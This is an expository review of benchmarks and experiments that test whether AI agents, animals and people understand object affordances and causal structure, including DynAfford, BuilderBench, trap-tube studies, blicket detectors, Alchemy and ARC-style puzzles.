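*ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DynAfford, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated kitchens and bathrooms, such as putting a cloth in a drawer. The instructions are of the same kind throughout, but the condition of the objects varies. In about half of the tasks, every object is ready for use. In the others, the microwave is occupied, a pan has been used, or the cloth is dirty. The agent can see this in its camera image, and it has to wait for the microwave or clean the object before going on.

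These are the success rates in percent for rooms that don't appear in the training data. FILM and CAPEAM are agents trained to follow household instructions, and LLM-Planner uses a language model to plan. ADAPT is an extra module that Chen and colleagues designed.

| Agent | All objects available | Some objects unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Planner | 4.77 | 0.00 |
| FILM | 16.73 | 1.82 |
| FILM with ADAPT | 21.51 | 10.75 |
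| CAPEAM | 37.05 | 1.41 |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 38.24 | 3.65 |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT, using GPT-4o | 37.25 | 1.41 |

CAPEAM's success rate fell from 37% to 1.4% (about 7 of 493 tasks), even though the researchers gave it the correct subgoals to rule out failures from choosing the wrong ones. This is strong evidence that CAPEAM had learned to carry out instructions without checking whether the objects were usable.

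Some of the drop probably has other causes. A task with a dirty pan takes more steps than one with a clean pan, which gives the agent more chances to go wrong. The mix of objects also differs. In the unfamiliar rooms, about half of the tasks with available objects involve an appliance, compared with only a third of those with unavailable objects, and no task with an unavailable object is a cloth task. Running each task twice, once with the object available and once without, would be more convincing.

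One run also shows that a failure can look like missing affordance knowledge when it has another cause. CAPEAM had to heat an egg, but the microwave was occupied. After failing to open the door, it began turning right and left on the spot. It kept turning even after the microwave became free, because it had no memory of the failed action, and the run ended after 797 steps. With ADAPT, it waited, tried again and finished in 206 steps. An agent that remembered failed actions might have managed this without knowing what "occupied" means, by trying the door again from time to time.

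Before the agent uses certain objects, ADAPT has a vision-language model compare the current view with pictures of the object in a usable and an unusable state. If the model classifies the object as unusable, a language model suggests what to do, such as waiting or cleaning it, and the agent then returns to its original plan. With ADAPT, FILM's success rate on tasks with unavailable objects rose almost sixfold, so many of its failures must have come from not noticing the problem or not knowing how to fix it. CAPEAM completed only about 11 more tasks out of 493.

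It's less clear that ADAPT has a general concept of whether an object is usable. Chen and colleagues trained its vision-language model on examples from DynAfford itself, labelled "available" or "unavailable", and the module only checks objects already identified as possibly unavailable. When they replaced the trained model with GPT-4o, which had no such training, CAPEAM did no better with ADAPT than without it. So the module may only have learned what dirty pans and occupied microwaves look like in this simulator. A microwave with a broken door would be a better test, because the training data would not have prepared ADAPT for it.

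Chen and colleagues also compared ADAPT with a set of rules that reads the true state of every object directly from the simulator. CAPEAM succeeded 6.15% of the time alone, 27.69% with ADAPT and 46.15% with these rules. The first two rates are far higher than in the main results, so the ranking of the three methods is more informative than their exact rates. The ranking suggests that reading an object's state from an image is a large part of the difficulty, but the agent still failed more than half of the time with perfect information about object states.

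An agent's actions can also change its affordances. In Craftax, a survival game, an agent can mine stone only after it has made a wooden pickaxe. *AGWM* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ordinary world model learns what usually follows an action but not whether the action is currently possible. If most attempts to mine stone in the training data succeeded, the model may predict that an agent with no pickaxe will get stone. On decisions that depended on such changes, an ordinary world model scored 0% in one environment and 2.5% in Craftax, where guessing would give about 6%. A model that explicitly tracks which actions are available scored 90.9% to 100% on new configurations.

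However, Zhang and colleagues gave the second model a diagram of which actions depend on which, and told it during training when the available actions had changed. They also measured it with a classifier trained as part of the model, but measured the ordinary model with a simple classifier fitted to its internal state afterwards. The result shows that a model that has this structure can use it in new combinations, but not that a model can discover it.

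### Building and using tools

In the tests so far, somebody had listed the relevant affordances in advance. In *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Castanyer and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to find them itself. It controls a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and receives target positions for some cubes. It succeeds if all of those cubes end up in position and stay there. The benchmark has 51 tasks, and the agent can practise a task over several episodes.

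The T-block task uses three cubes, each 4 cm wide. One goes on the floor and the other two sit side by side on top of it, with their centres 2 cm to either side of the bottom cube's centre. If the bottom cube is square to the others, its top also extends 2 cm to either side, so each upper cube's centre of mass is exactly above the edge and the slightest nudge tips it off. Turning the bottom cube by 45 degrees solves the problem. Half of its diagonal is $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ cm, so each centre of mass is now 0.83 cm inside the edge. The turn changes the bottom cube's affordances, because it can now support both upper cubes stably at the same target positions.

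Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which could use high-level commands to pick up and place cubes. When the models could write themselves notes between episodes, they averaged over 90% on the easy tasks, which only require placing cubes in a sensible order. On the 27 hard tasks, including the T-block, they scored almost zero. The researchers ran each model once per task, and stronger models have come out since. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the best current models, and the records of what went wrong are more useful.

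*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, 2026) includes some of Claude's notes. On the T-block, Claude kept trying to put an upper cube on the unturned base, and speculated that the two upper cubes might steady each other once both were in place. It eventually decided that two cubes out of three was the maximum. In its last notes, it mentions "wedging, angling" as possible solutions but dismisses them as unlikely. Claude apparently came close to the right idea but didn't try it, which looks more like a failure of search than a lack of knowledge about cubes.

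In another task, four cubes fit together on the floor only if the robot turns each one by 45 degrees. Claude had the width and position of every cube, so it could have calculated that they would overlap. Instead it attributed the failures to an inaccurate gripper and kept trying to put cubes where others already were. Ghugare and colleagues interpret this as either a poor model of physics or a failure to use that model in planning. Even a good plan might not have been enough, because the gripper's fingers don't fit between the cubes and the robot has to nudge the last one into place. The AI models rarely used such fine movements.

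The best candidate for a failure caused by missing affordance knowledge is on a task where two cubes must be stacked in mid-air. The robot can do this by picking up both cubes at once and holding them there. Claude guessed that there was an invisible platform under the target, although a cube had already fallen to the floor at that spot. Nothing in its notes suggests that it considered gripping two cubes together. But it may have known that this was possible and not thought of it, and the videos and notes aren't enough to tell. Evaluators could ask the model whether the gripper can hold two cubes. They could also tell it the solution and see whether it succeeds, since an agent that still fails has a problem with control or planning.

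*KinDER* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) makes it somewhat easier to separate these causes because it compares 13 methods with different strengths. In one of its environments, a robot has to press buttons and needs a stick for those out of reach. A conventional planner, given human-written descriptions of its skills and their effects, succeeded in 99% of levels with one button, 26% with three, 2% with five and none with ten. The planner had the same information about the stick throughout, so the decline must be a failure of search. A benchmark with only ten-button levels would make it look as if the planner knew nothing about sticks.

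GPT-5.2 succeeded in 25% of the one-button levels using the same skills as the planner, and in 44% when its prompt included examples. The skills handle the movements, so weak control can't explain most of the difference from 99%. But GPT-5.2 might have failed to recognize that the stick extended its reach, or recognized this and planned badly. The published success rates also combine levels where the button is within reach with levels where it isn't, so an agent that never touched the stick could get a respectable score.

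Poor control is a more likely cause of failure in an environment where the robot has to open a drawer and sweep five small objects into it. Huang and colleagues measured how often a policy trained to imitate about 100 human demonstrations completed each stage. It opened the drawer in 87% of runs and picked up the sweeper in 74%, but swept at least some objects in only 22% and all of them in 14%. The robot often held the right tool but couldn't use it well. Picking up the sweeper isn't evidence that it knew what the tool was for, though, since imitating the demonstrations would produce the same action without that knowledge.

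The same is true of the benchmark's most surprising success. In a task that requires using a hook to pull an object out from among obstacles, the robot model π0.5 succeeded 43% of the time and every other method at most 1%. Another imitation policy, trained on the same demonstrations, scored 0%, so π0.5 must have benefited from its earlier training. But π0.5 had still seen people use this hook for this purpose. Huang and colleagues say that robots should be able to improvise, for example by using a rock to pitch a tent. They could test this by replacing the hook with a straight stick and a bent pipe and seeing which one the robot picks up.

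### Unusual uses and working designs

Tests that only require answers in words avoid the problem of physical control. The psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson used this kind of test in 2000, with short stories about people using objects in unusual ways. In one, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with leaves or, in another version, with water. People find the leaves sensible and the water absurd, even if they have never heard of anyone doing either. A computer model of the time, which measured how closely words were related from the texts they appeared in, could not distinguish the workable uses from the unworkable ones.

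The test is designed so that familiar associations between words don't reveal the answer. The original stories would be weak evidence about today's language models, since they have been in print for 26 years and may be in the training data, but new ones are easy to write. Even new stories would test only whether a model can recognise a workable idea, which is easier than coming up with one. A model could correctly judge that a turned cube supports two others and still never propose turning it.

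*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task where they have to come up with the idea themselves. A model receives the name and picture of an object, such as a wheelchair, and designs it from parts, including the joints that let it move. Its score depends on whether the design holds together and whether it would work. The table gives average scores out of 100 over 200 objects.

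| What the score measures | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts don't run into each other | 95.9 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| Structure is stable | 86.7 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| Has the parts it needs to function | 45.3 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Joints move as they should | 41.7 | 42.5 | 42.7 |
| Works in a simulation | 19.2 | 20.8 | 22.1 |

A benchmark that scored only appearance and stability would not detect that a wheelchair's wheels don't turn. When Liu and colleagues added an explicit description of what the object's parts should do, the score for having the necessary parts rose by an average of 10.3 points across models, and the score for working in simulation rose by 12.0. Three rounds of feedback and revision improved scores by only about 2%.

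So the models had left out some functions that they were able to build. Some of the first gain was to be expected, because the descriptions and the list of parts used for scoring both draw on Wikipedia. The gain in simulation is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether the models didn't know what the objects had to do or knew and didn't apply it. To find out, Liu and colleagues could ask each model, before it starts building, to list what a wheelchair must be able to do, and then compare the list with the design.

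## Testing whether an agent has learned causes

An agent can learn that pushing a stick into a tube gets food out without learning what would make the food fall. Comparative psychologists, who study how animals think, tried to distinguish these two kinds of learning long before anyone tried it with artificial agents. Animals couldn't explain their choices, so the psychologists had to design tests in which an animal's behavior would show which kind of learning had occurred.

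### The trap tube

The usual apparatus is a clear horizontal tube with a hole in its underside and a small container, the trap, beneath the hole. Food lies inside the tube to one side of the trap, and the animal can push it with a stick from either end. The food comes out of the tube if the animal pushes it away from the trap, but falls in if the animal pushes it toward the trap.

In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli tested four monkeys that could already push food out of a plain tube. Each had 140 attempts. Three performed at chance, but the fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of its last 60 attempts.

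Further tests showed that Rb chose which end to push from by its distance from the food. When the trap is in the middle, the food is always nearer to one end, and pushing from the far end always works. But in a 60 cm tube with the trap 10 cm and the food 15 cm from the left end, pushing from the far end, now the right, drives the food into the trap. With an off-centre trap like this, Rb succeeded in only 20% of its attempts. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the monkey was probably following a rule that now led it to the wrong end.

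Two chimpanzees later did much better with an off-centre trap. One failed only on its first attempt, and the other made three errors in 30 attempts. They may have understood the trap, or started with the distance rule and replaced it after losing food. The first attempt is the best evidence because the animal has had no feedback on the new arrangement, but each animal provides only one.

### A control that people fail

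Researchers also turned the tube upside down, so that the trap sat above the food and could not catch anything. They reasoned that an animal that understood the trap would now push from either end, while one acting from habit would keep avoiding the trap. Megan, a chimpanzee that had solved the original task, pushed from the far end in 39 of 40 attempts. The researchers concluded that she didn't understand how the trap worked.

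Psychologists later gave similar tubes to ten undergraduates, with M&Ms as the food. The students avoided the working trap in all 50 attempts where this was possible. When the traps were upside down and the sweet was nearer to one end, they still pushed from the end farther from it in 36 of 40 attempts. They seem to have done this to move the sweet the shortest distance, since they used both ends equally often when it lay in the middle.

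In a different test, students looked at drawings of a table with two rakes, each of which could pull in a reward. One rake was on the same side as a hole, but the hole was not in the reward's path. Of 19 students, 15 chose the other rake. They probably understood gravity and saw no reason to go near the hole.

These results undermine the logic of the upside-down tube. Suppose an animal acting from habit always avoids the harmless trap, and an animal that understands it does so 90% of the time, as the students did. One observation of an animal avoiding the trap then changes the odds in favour of habit by a factor of only

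$$\frac{P(\text{avoids} \mid \text{habit})}{P(\text{avoids} \mid \text{understanding})} = \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 1.1$$

In a trap-tube test, an animal can get the food from either end when the trap is harmless, so its choice of end may reflect a preference rather than a lack of knowledge. An agent that fetches a key when the door is already open may also be acting on a preference. A test of causal knowledge has to change the environment so that the old habit leads to a loss.

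### New tubes and glued strings

In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton (2006) tested rooks on a tube with two traps, only one of which catches food, so every trial has a wrong choice. They used it in place of the upside-down control, which they call conceptually flawed. Seven of eight rooks solved the first version, and all seven still succeeded when the tube's appearance changed. The seven then faced two more tasks in which no single visual feature marked the right choice throughout. Six failed, and one female solved both.

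Her success is unlikely to be luck. If a guessing bird has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each task, the chance that at least one of seven such birds passes both is about 1.7%. But Tebbich and colleagues leave open the possibility that she worked out a more abstract rule about the tubes without any understanding of the forces involved.

Three of six New Caledonian crows learned to avoid the trap in a tube, but they failed when the tube had two holes and only one had a base, so that food pushed into the other fell straight through. Taylor (2020) concludes that the crows couldn't switch from avoiding a hole to avoiding the base of a trap. They had learned that food is lost in holes, a causal regularity of a kind, but not why it is lost.

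Povinelli and Henley (2020) object to this whole way of testing. A transfer task can show higher-order reasoning only if it looks familiar enough for the animal to recognise the problem but unfamiliar enough that the animal can't solve it by appearance. They argue that researchers wrongly assume they have found this balance. This is a serious problem for the rook that passed, since it may have used a visual rule that nobody thought of. The same problem came up with the agents that followed a colour channel instead of a colour or a shape.

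One way to test whether an agent has learned a cause is to keep the appearance of a task but remove the cause. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) describes an experiment with six chimpanzees and six bonobos. Each ape could pull one of two strings with food at the far end, but one string had a 5 cm gap. Eight of the twelve learned to pull the unbroken string. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the researchers stuck a broken and an unbroken string on top of the lid, directly above the real ones. The apes could see almost the same pattern as before, and the same choice earned the food, but none solved this version in 100 attempts.

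If the apes had only associated a visible gap with no food, they should have learned both versions about equally well, so they were probably using the strings' connection to the food. They may also have paid less attention to the strings on the lid, though the position of the pieces made them hard to miss. A similar test for artificial agents would compare how quickly an agent learns from a cue that has a causal role in the task and from an identical cue that only predicts the answer. Learning equally quickly from both would be no evidence that the agent treats causes differently from correlations.

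Failures in these experiments can also have many causes. *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem* (2009) found that including a tool greatly affected whether chimpanzees could solve the problem. A chimpanzee that fails with a stick may therefore understand the trap but struggle with the added demands of using the stick. Seed and colleagues also mention apes that chose correctly between strings or pieces of cloth but only guessed when the objects were wooden canes.

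### Which objects switch on the machine

The standard test for children is the blicket detector, a machine that lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. An object's appearance doesn't show whether it is a blicket, so the child has to work that out from what the machine does. The machine may follow a disjunctive (OR) rule, where any one blicket activates it, or a conjunctive (AND) rule, where all the blickets must be on it together.

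Suppose a child watches someone put four objects on the machine in these combinations:

| On the machine | Times | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube and yellow cylinder | 4 | On |
| Blue sphere | 1 | On |
| Green cube | 1 | Off |

Going by co-occurrence, the red cube looks like a better candidate than the blue sphere, because the cube was there four times when the machine lit up and the sphere only once. But the cube was never on the machine without the cylinder.

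There are $2^4 = 16$ possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. The sphere worked alone, and the red cube and cylinder worked together without it, so the rule must be OR. The sphere is a blicket and the green cube isn't. Three hypotheses remain, because the cylinder, the red cube, or both could also be blickets. The child then puts the red cube on the machine alone, and the machine stays off. The red cube is therefore not a blicket, and the cylinder is. A learner that counts co-occurrences would still prefer the red cube to the sphere by four to one.

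The value of such a test can be measured in bits. If $N_{t-1}$ hypotheses fit the evidence before test $t$ and $N_t$ fit it afterwards, the information gain is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t}\right)$$

In the example, the gain is $\log_2(3/1) \approx 1.58$ bits. If the child had put the sphere on the machine again, the gain would have been zero.

In *EST*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an environment with nine objects, three to eight of which are blickets, meaning objects that activate a machine. The rule is always OR, so any one blicket is enough. The agent sees four demonstrations, chosen so that counting co-occurrences fails, and then has up to ten steps for its own experiments. Agents trained by reinforcement learning did poorly even when they received an exact list of the objects on the machine instead of an image, so poor vision can't be the main explanation.

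The blicket detector can also test transfer, because a learner can carry over the type of rule but not the identity of the blickets. A belief about what type of rule such machines follow is called an "overhypothesis". *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) describes an experiment in which some children saw the possible rules first and others didn't, and then all of them explored a new machine with three new objects. Artificial agents did not do well on this kind of test. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), earlier agents trained by reinforcement or imitation learned the causal structures in their training but couldn't generalise to new configurations.

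### Language models as experimenters

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, explore a text version of the blicket detector and then answer questions about it. The models were reliable when the rule was OR but struggled when it was AND. This held across model families, sizes and prompts, and performance got worse as the task became more complex.

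Human adults have a similar bias. In earlier experiments, adults who saw evidence for an AND rule on one set of objects tended to go back to an OR rule when the evidence about new objects was ambiguous, while four-year-olds kept using the AND rule. GX-Chen and colleagues found that language models behaved like the adults, and suggest that the models may have learned this bias from their training data.

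The proposed remedy is to have the model list many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose tests that eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, models did as well with AND rules as with OR rules, even with eight objects. This suggests that the models could represent and reason about an AND rule but seldom considered one without help. If so, their low scores came more from failing to consider the right hypothesis than from lacking the concept.

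Newer models did much better. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, used a machine with four objects, two of which were "nexioms", a new word chosen to avoid associations with blickets. The participants could test any combination and stop whenever they liked. These are the numbers that identified both the rule and the exact pair of objects:

| Participant | AND rule | OR rule |
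|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 was clearly better than adults in general at AND rules (92% against 67%). Samiei and colleagues write that models still lag behind the top-performing humans on these rules, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. Stronger models have come out since, so it would be a mistake to treat AND rules as a lasting weakness of language models.

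Even so, GPT-5's score doesn't show that it has a general ability to discover causes. A simple script would get every game right by first testing each of the four objects alone. If any of them switches the machine on, the rule is OR and those objects are the nexioms. Otherwise the rule is AND, and the script tries pairs until one works. The script needs four tests under OR and, because there are six pairs, an average of 7.5 under AND. GPT-5 used about 10.4 in the AND games it got right. The new word "nexiom" may also disguise the task less well from a model trained on decades of blicket research than from a person who has never heard of it.

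Adding an object that stops the others from working would be a useful test, because the script would fail. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) moves closer to such a test by enlarging the set of possible rules. It also makes models alternate between guessing and testing for 45 turns, so researchers can measure confirmation bias by comparing how many tests fit the model's current guess with how many go against it.

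Low scores can also be misleading. Samiei and colleagues had a second group of adults watch the tests the first group had chosen, so both groups saw the same evidence. Under the AND rule, 69% of the people who chose the tests identified the right objects, but only 45% of those who watched did. The watchers presumably understood the idea that both objects are needed just as well, but they may have had other hypotheses in mind that someone else's tests did little to settle.

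It's also unclear how far the resemblance to human adults extends. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares over 20 language models with people on problems in which two causes share an effect. If the grass is wet and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it, learning that it rained should make the sprinkler seem less likely to have been on, but people tend to adjust too little. Most of the models didn't have this bias and reasoned more strictly by rule. The two results don't contradict each other, because these problems provide the causal structure, whereas a blicket task requires finding it. But they make it harder to explain the models' mistakes simply as human-like thinking.

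A blicket detector is also unusually informative, since the learner sees the result of every test. *CausalGame* (2026) hides some of the relevant information. In one scenario, the agent sees only the drones that survived. If a hit to the engine always brings a drone down, none of the survivors will have engine damage, and an agent that reinforces the most damaged parts will protect the wrong ones. The evaluation is designed to distinguish causal reasoning from a good rating obtained by luck, and none of the agents tested showed reliable causal thinking. An agent could do very well at blicket tasks and still fail this test, because those tasks never require it to consider why it sees some results and not others.

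### A chemistry that changes every game

A script for the blicket detector works because there are so few possible machines. *Alchemy*, a video game released in 2021 by Wang, King and colleagues, makes such shortcuts much harder because it has 167,424 possible sets of causal rules.

In each trial, the agent has a minute to work with three stones and twelve potions. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and are worth −3, −1, +1 or +15 points. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The agent scores points by dropping stones into a cauldron. The rules, called the chemistry, stay the same for all ten trials of an episode. The program then picks a new chemistry for the next episode, so a red potion that made stones larger in one episode might turn them blue in the next.

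Some principles hold in every chemistry, and an agent can learn them over many episodes. Only eight kinds of stone can occur in an episode, and they correspond to the corners of a cube. A potion moves a stone along an edge of the cube, always in the same direction. Potions also come in pairs with opposite effects, such as red and green.

Suppose an agent sees a red potion make a small stone large. A cube has four parallel edges in each direction, so this one observation lets the agent predict seven results it hasn't seen, namely what red will do to the other three kinds of small stone and what green will do to all four kinds of large stone. If the chemistry has missing edges, some of those potions will do nothing. Learning to learn in this way is called meta-learning.

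Wang and colleagues trained two of the strongest agents of the time, IMPALA and VMPO, for about 4.4 million episodes each, then measured their average scores over 1,000 episodes without further training. They also trained VMPO on a symbolic version of the game, which replaces the images with a list of the stones and potions and removes the need to move around.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
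| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| VMPO | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

VMPO's score of 156 is equivalent to more than ten stones of the highest value, and an agent couldn't get it without learning to handle stones, potions and the cauldron. But it looks much less impressive when compared with the last three rows, which are reference agents that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand.

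The random heuristic picks a stone, dips it in random potions until it is worth 15 points, drops it in the cauldron and starts on another. It knows nothing about the chemistry. The ideal observer knows the general principles but not the current chemistry. It keeps track of every chemistry that fits what it has seen and searches through the possible actions for those with the best expected score by the end of the trial. The oracle knows the chemistry from the start. We can place an agent's score $S$ between the first two:

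$$\frac{S - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{ideal}} - S_{\text{random}}} = \frac{156.2 - 145.7}{284.4 - 145.7} \approx 0.08$$

VMPO got only 8% of the benefit available from inferring the chemistry, and IMPALA did worse than the random heuristic. The ideal observer came within about four points of the oracle, so an agent that knows how to find out the chemistry loses few points doing so. Without these comparisons, one could have attributed VMPO's score to the game giving players too little information to do much better.

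A low score could still come from poor planning or poor vision, so Wang and colleagues looked at what VMPO did. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth trial than in the first because by then it had learned their effects. VMPO used just as many in both. The researchers also calculated how many chemistries were still consistent with what happened in each of VMPO's episodes. By the end of an episode, VMPO's actions had revealed most of what it needed to know, but it kept dipping stones as if it had learned nothing.

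They then wrote two simple policies, one that used the fact that potions come in opposite pairs and one that didn't, and checked which better predicted the agent's moves. The policy that used the pairs better predicted the ideal observer's moves, while the other better predicted those of VMPO and the random heuristic. This comparison covers only one of the principles, but it is more specific than a score because it identifies something the agent wasn't using.

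VMPO did no better in the symbolic version, so vision and movement weren't the main problem. To get started in the 3D game, the agents had first trained on a single chemistry with extra reward for using potions, which might have taught them to use too many. The symbolic agent got the same score without this training, which helps rule out that explanation.

When the researchers gave the symbolic agent a description of the current chemistry, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's. It also improved greatly when they gave it only the list of chemistries that were still possible. Evidently the agent could plan well enough with this information but could not infer the chemistry from its own experience.

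The architecture could learn this, however, so VMPO's failure was a result of how it had been trained. Wang and colleagues trained another version of the agent to play the game and also report how many stones and potions of each kind were present. In the symbolic version of the game, this agent approached the ideal observer's score without any extra information during the test, and it used fewer potions as the episode went on.

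Wang and colleagues write that matching the ideal observer would show a thorough understanding of the task's structure. This is a little too strong. With 4.4 million training episodes and 167,424 chemistries, an agent meets each chemistry about 26 times on average, and the symbolic agent trained for about a billion episodes. An agent with enough memory could memorise chemistries, recognise the current one from a few clues and recall what to do. It would have to gather and use evidence, which is more than VMPO did, but it might fail with a chemistry it hadn't memorised. Testing agents on chemistries kept out of training would check for this. The agent can also tell that the rules have changed because a new episode starts, whereas some tasks in AutumnBench, the benchmark from Warrier and colleagues, require the agent to notice a change itself.

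### Choosing which causes to vary

Alchemy changes many causal relations at once, but two other benchmarks let researchers vary them separately. One of them, CausalWorld, simulates a three-fingered robot that pushes, lifts and stacks blocks. Researchers can change the size, mass or colour of a block, the friction of the floor, or the shape the robot has to build, and can keep some ranges of values out of training. If the robot fails only when the blocks get heavier, they know that the extra mass caused the failure.

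Success is harder to interpret. A robot that always grips hard enough for the heaviest block will cope with every change in mass, even if nothing inside it represents mass. Some theorems link robustness under enough changes to having a causal model, but a test that varies only mass includes far too few kinds of changes for them to apply. A better test would include fragile blocks, so that the robot had to adjust its grip.

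*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, also 2021) presents environments in which the tester chooses the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In one of them, when the agent changes the colour of a block, other blocks may also change colour, according to the graph. The tester can set the numbers of blocks and arrows, the length of the causal chains and how random the effects are.

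If four arrows join five blocks in a chain, changing the first block can affect all the others. If four of the blocks each have an arrow to the fifth instead, changing any one of them affects at most one other block. Both graphs have the same number of blocks and arrows, so neither number can explain a difference in performance. Ke and colleagues found that models that represent objects separately were much better at pairwise interactions than models that compress the whole image into a single code. But even the models that represent objects separately had difficulty with long chains.

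In one test, Ke and colleagues have a model predict the effects of random interventions in new episodes. The causal graph is the same as in training, so a model that has memorized that graph will pass. It may have learned real causal relations, but passing doesn't show that it can discover others. Ke and colleagues therefore propose a second test with graphs that are similar but not identical to the training one. They also have agents use the models to reach goals, because they found that standard measures of prediction didn't always reflect how well a model performed.

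In the other environment, heavier blocks push lighter ones, and the tester decides how colour relates to weight. If every colour has an arbitrary weight, even a perfect learner can't tell how heavy a block of a new colour is without pushing it, so failing on the first attempt is no evidence against an agent. If darker blocks are always heavier, a good learner should be able to predict immediately how a block of a new shade will behave. But a model that has learned "dark pushes light" will make the same prediction without any notion of weight. To tell the difference, a tester could make a pale block heavy, let the agent see it push one darker block, and ask the agent what the pale block will do to another.

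## Puzzles that require a rule inferred from a few examples

In a few-example puzzle, the solver sees a handful of examples of a rule and has to apply the rule to a new case. It can't experiment first, as an Alchemy agent can by dipping stones in a potion until it knows what the potion does. The best-known puzzles of this kind are in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has its own rule, so stored answers to earlier puzzles should be of little use.

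### One puzzle, three rules

An ARC puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid is what the rule makes of the first. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten possible colours. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce the whole output grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Language models usually receive each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. Here is a small invented puzzle in that form, where 0 is an empty cell:

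$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3&3\\0&0&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&3&3\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}6&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&5&5\\0&0&0\\0&4&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}5&5&5\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The intended rule is "remove the lower object". But the lower object also has the smaller digit in all three examples, so "remove the object with the smaller digit" fits just as well. So does "clear the bottom row". Now take this test input:

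$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&0&7\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\;?$$

The intended rule leaves only the 4, the digit rule leaves only the 7, and the row rule changes nothing. If the test input had an 8 in the top row and a 5 in the bottom row instead, all three rules would give the right answer. A person who saw the puzzle in colour would be unlikely to think of the digit rule, because the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours, which have no numerical order.

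Coincidences like this are hard to avoid with so few examples. Suppose that an irrelevant feature, such as having the smaller digit, belongs to the lower object half of the time. It then fits all $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$. If there are $k$ independent features of this kind, the probability that at least one of them fits is

$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)^k$$

With three examples and ten features, this comes to 74%. Most ARC rules involve more than a choice between two objects, which makes coincidences rarer, but a solver can combine features into far more than ten candidate rules.

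In this simple model, an unintended rule would also give the right answer for half of all new inputs. It would get all ten of ten new inputs right about once in 1,000 times, so adding test inputs is an easy way to detect it.

### Answer choices that give the answer away

Some puzzle formats have a worse problem, because a solver can find the answer without looking at the puzzle. RAVEN, a dataset from 2019, contains computer-generated versions of Raven's progressive matrices, a long-established intelligence test for people. The solver sees a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing and picks the missing figure from eight options. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, trained models on the eight options alone. These models scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

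The leak arose because the program made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle, and that three of the wrong options have a different shape, two a different size and two a different colour. Five of the eight options are then triangles, six are large and six are black. A solver that picks the most common value of each attribute gets the right answer without knowing anything about the rule.

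Hu and colleagues repaired this by building the options in stages. They start with the right answer and make a copy with a different shape, say a square. They then copy both in a different size, giving four options, and copy all four in a different colour, giving eight. Each shape, size and colour now appears in exactly four options, so counting how often each one appears no longer helps. On the repaired dataset, models that saw only the options did about as well as guessing.

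Evaluators can run the same control on any multiple-choice benchmark by hiding the question. ARC doesn't need this control, because the solver has to construct the answer. But the digits in the invented puzzle also give the solver information that the puzzle's designer didn't intend. Hiding the examples wouldn't reveal this problem, because the solver infers the digit rule from the examples.

### One concept in many puzzles

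A solver might find a rule about digits that solves one puzzle about "above" and "below", but that rule won't help much with other puzzles about the same concept. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev et al., 2023) uses this idea in puzzles designed around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten handmade puzzles with three test inputs each, for 480 test inputs in all. One puzzle about top and bottom might require removing the highest and lowest objects, and another might require recolouring them.

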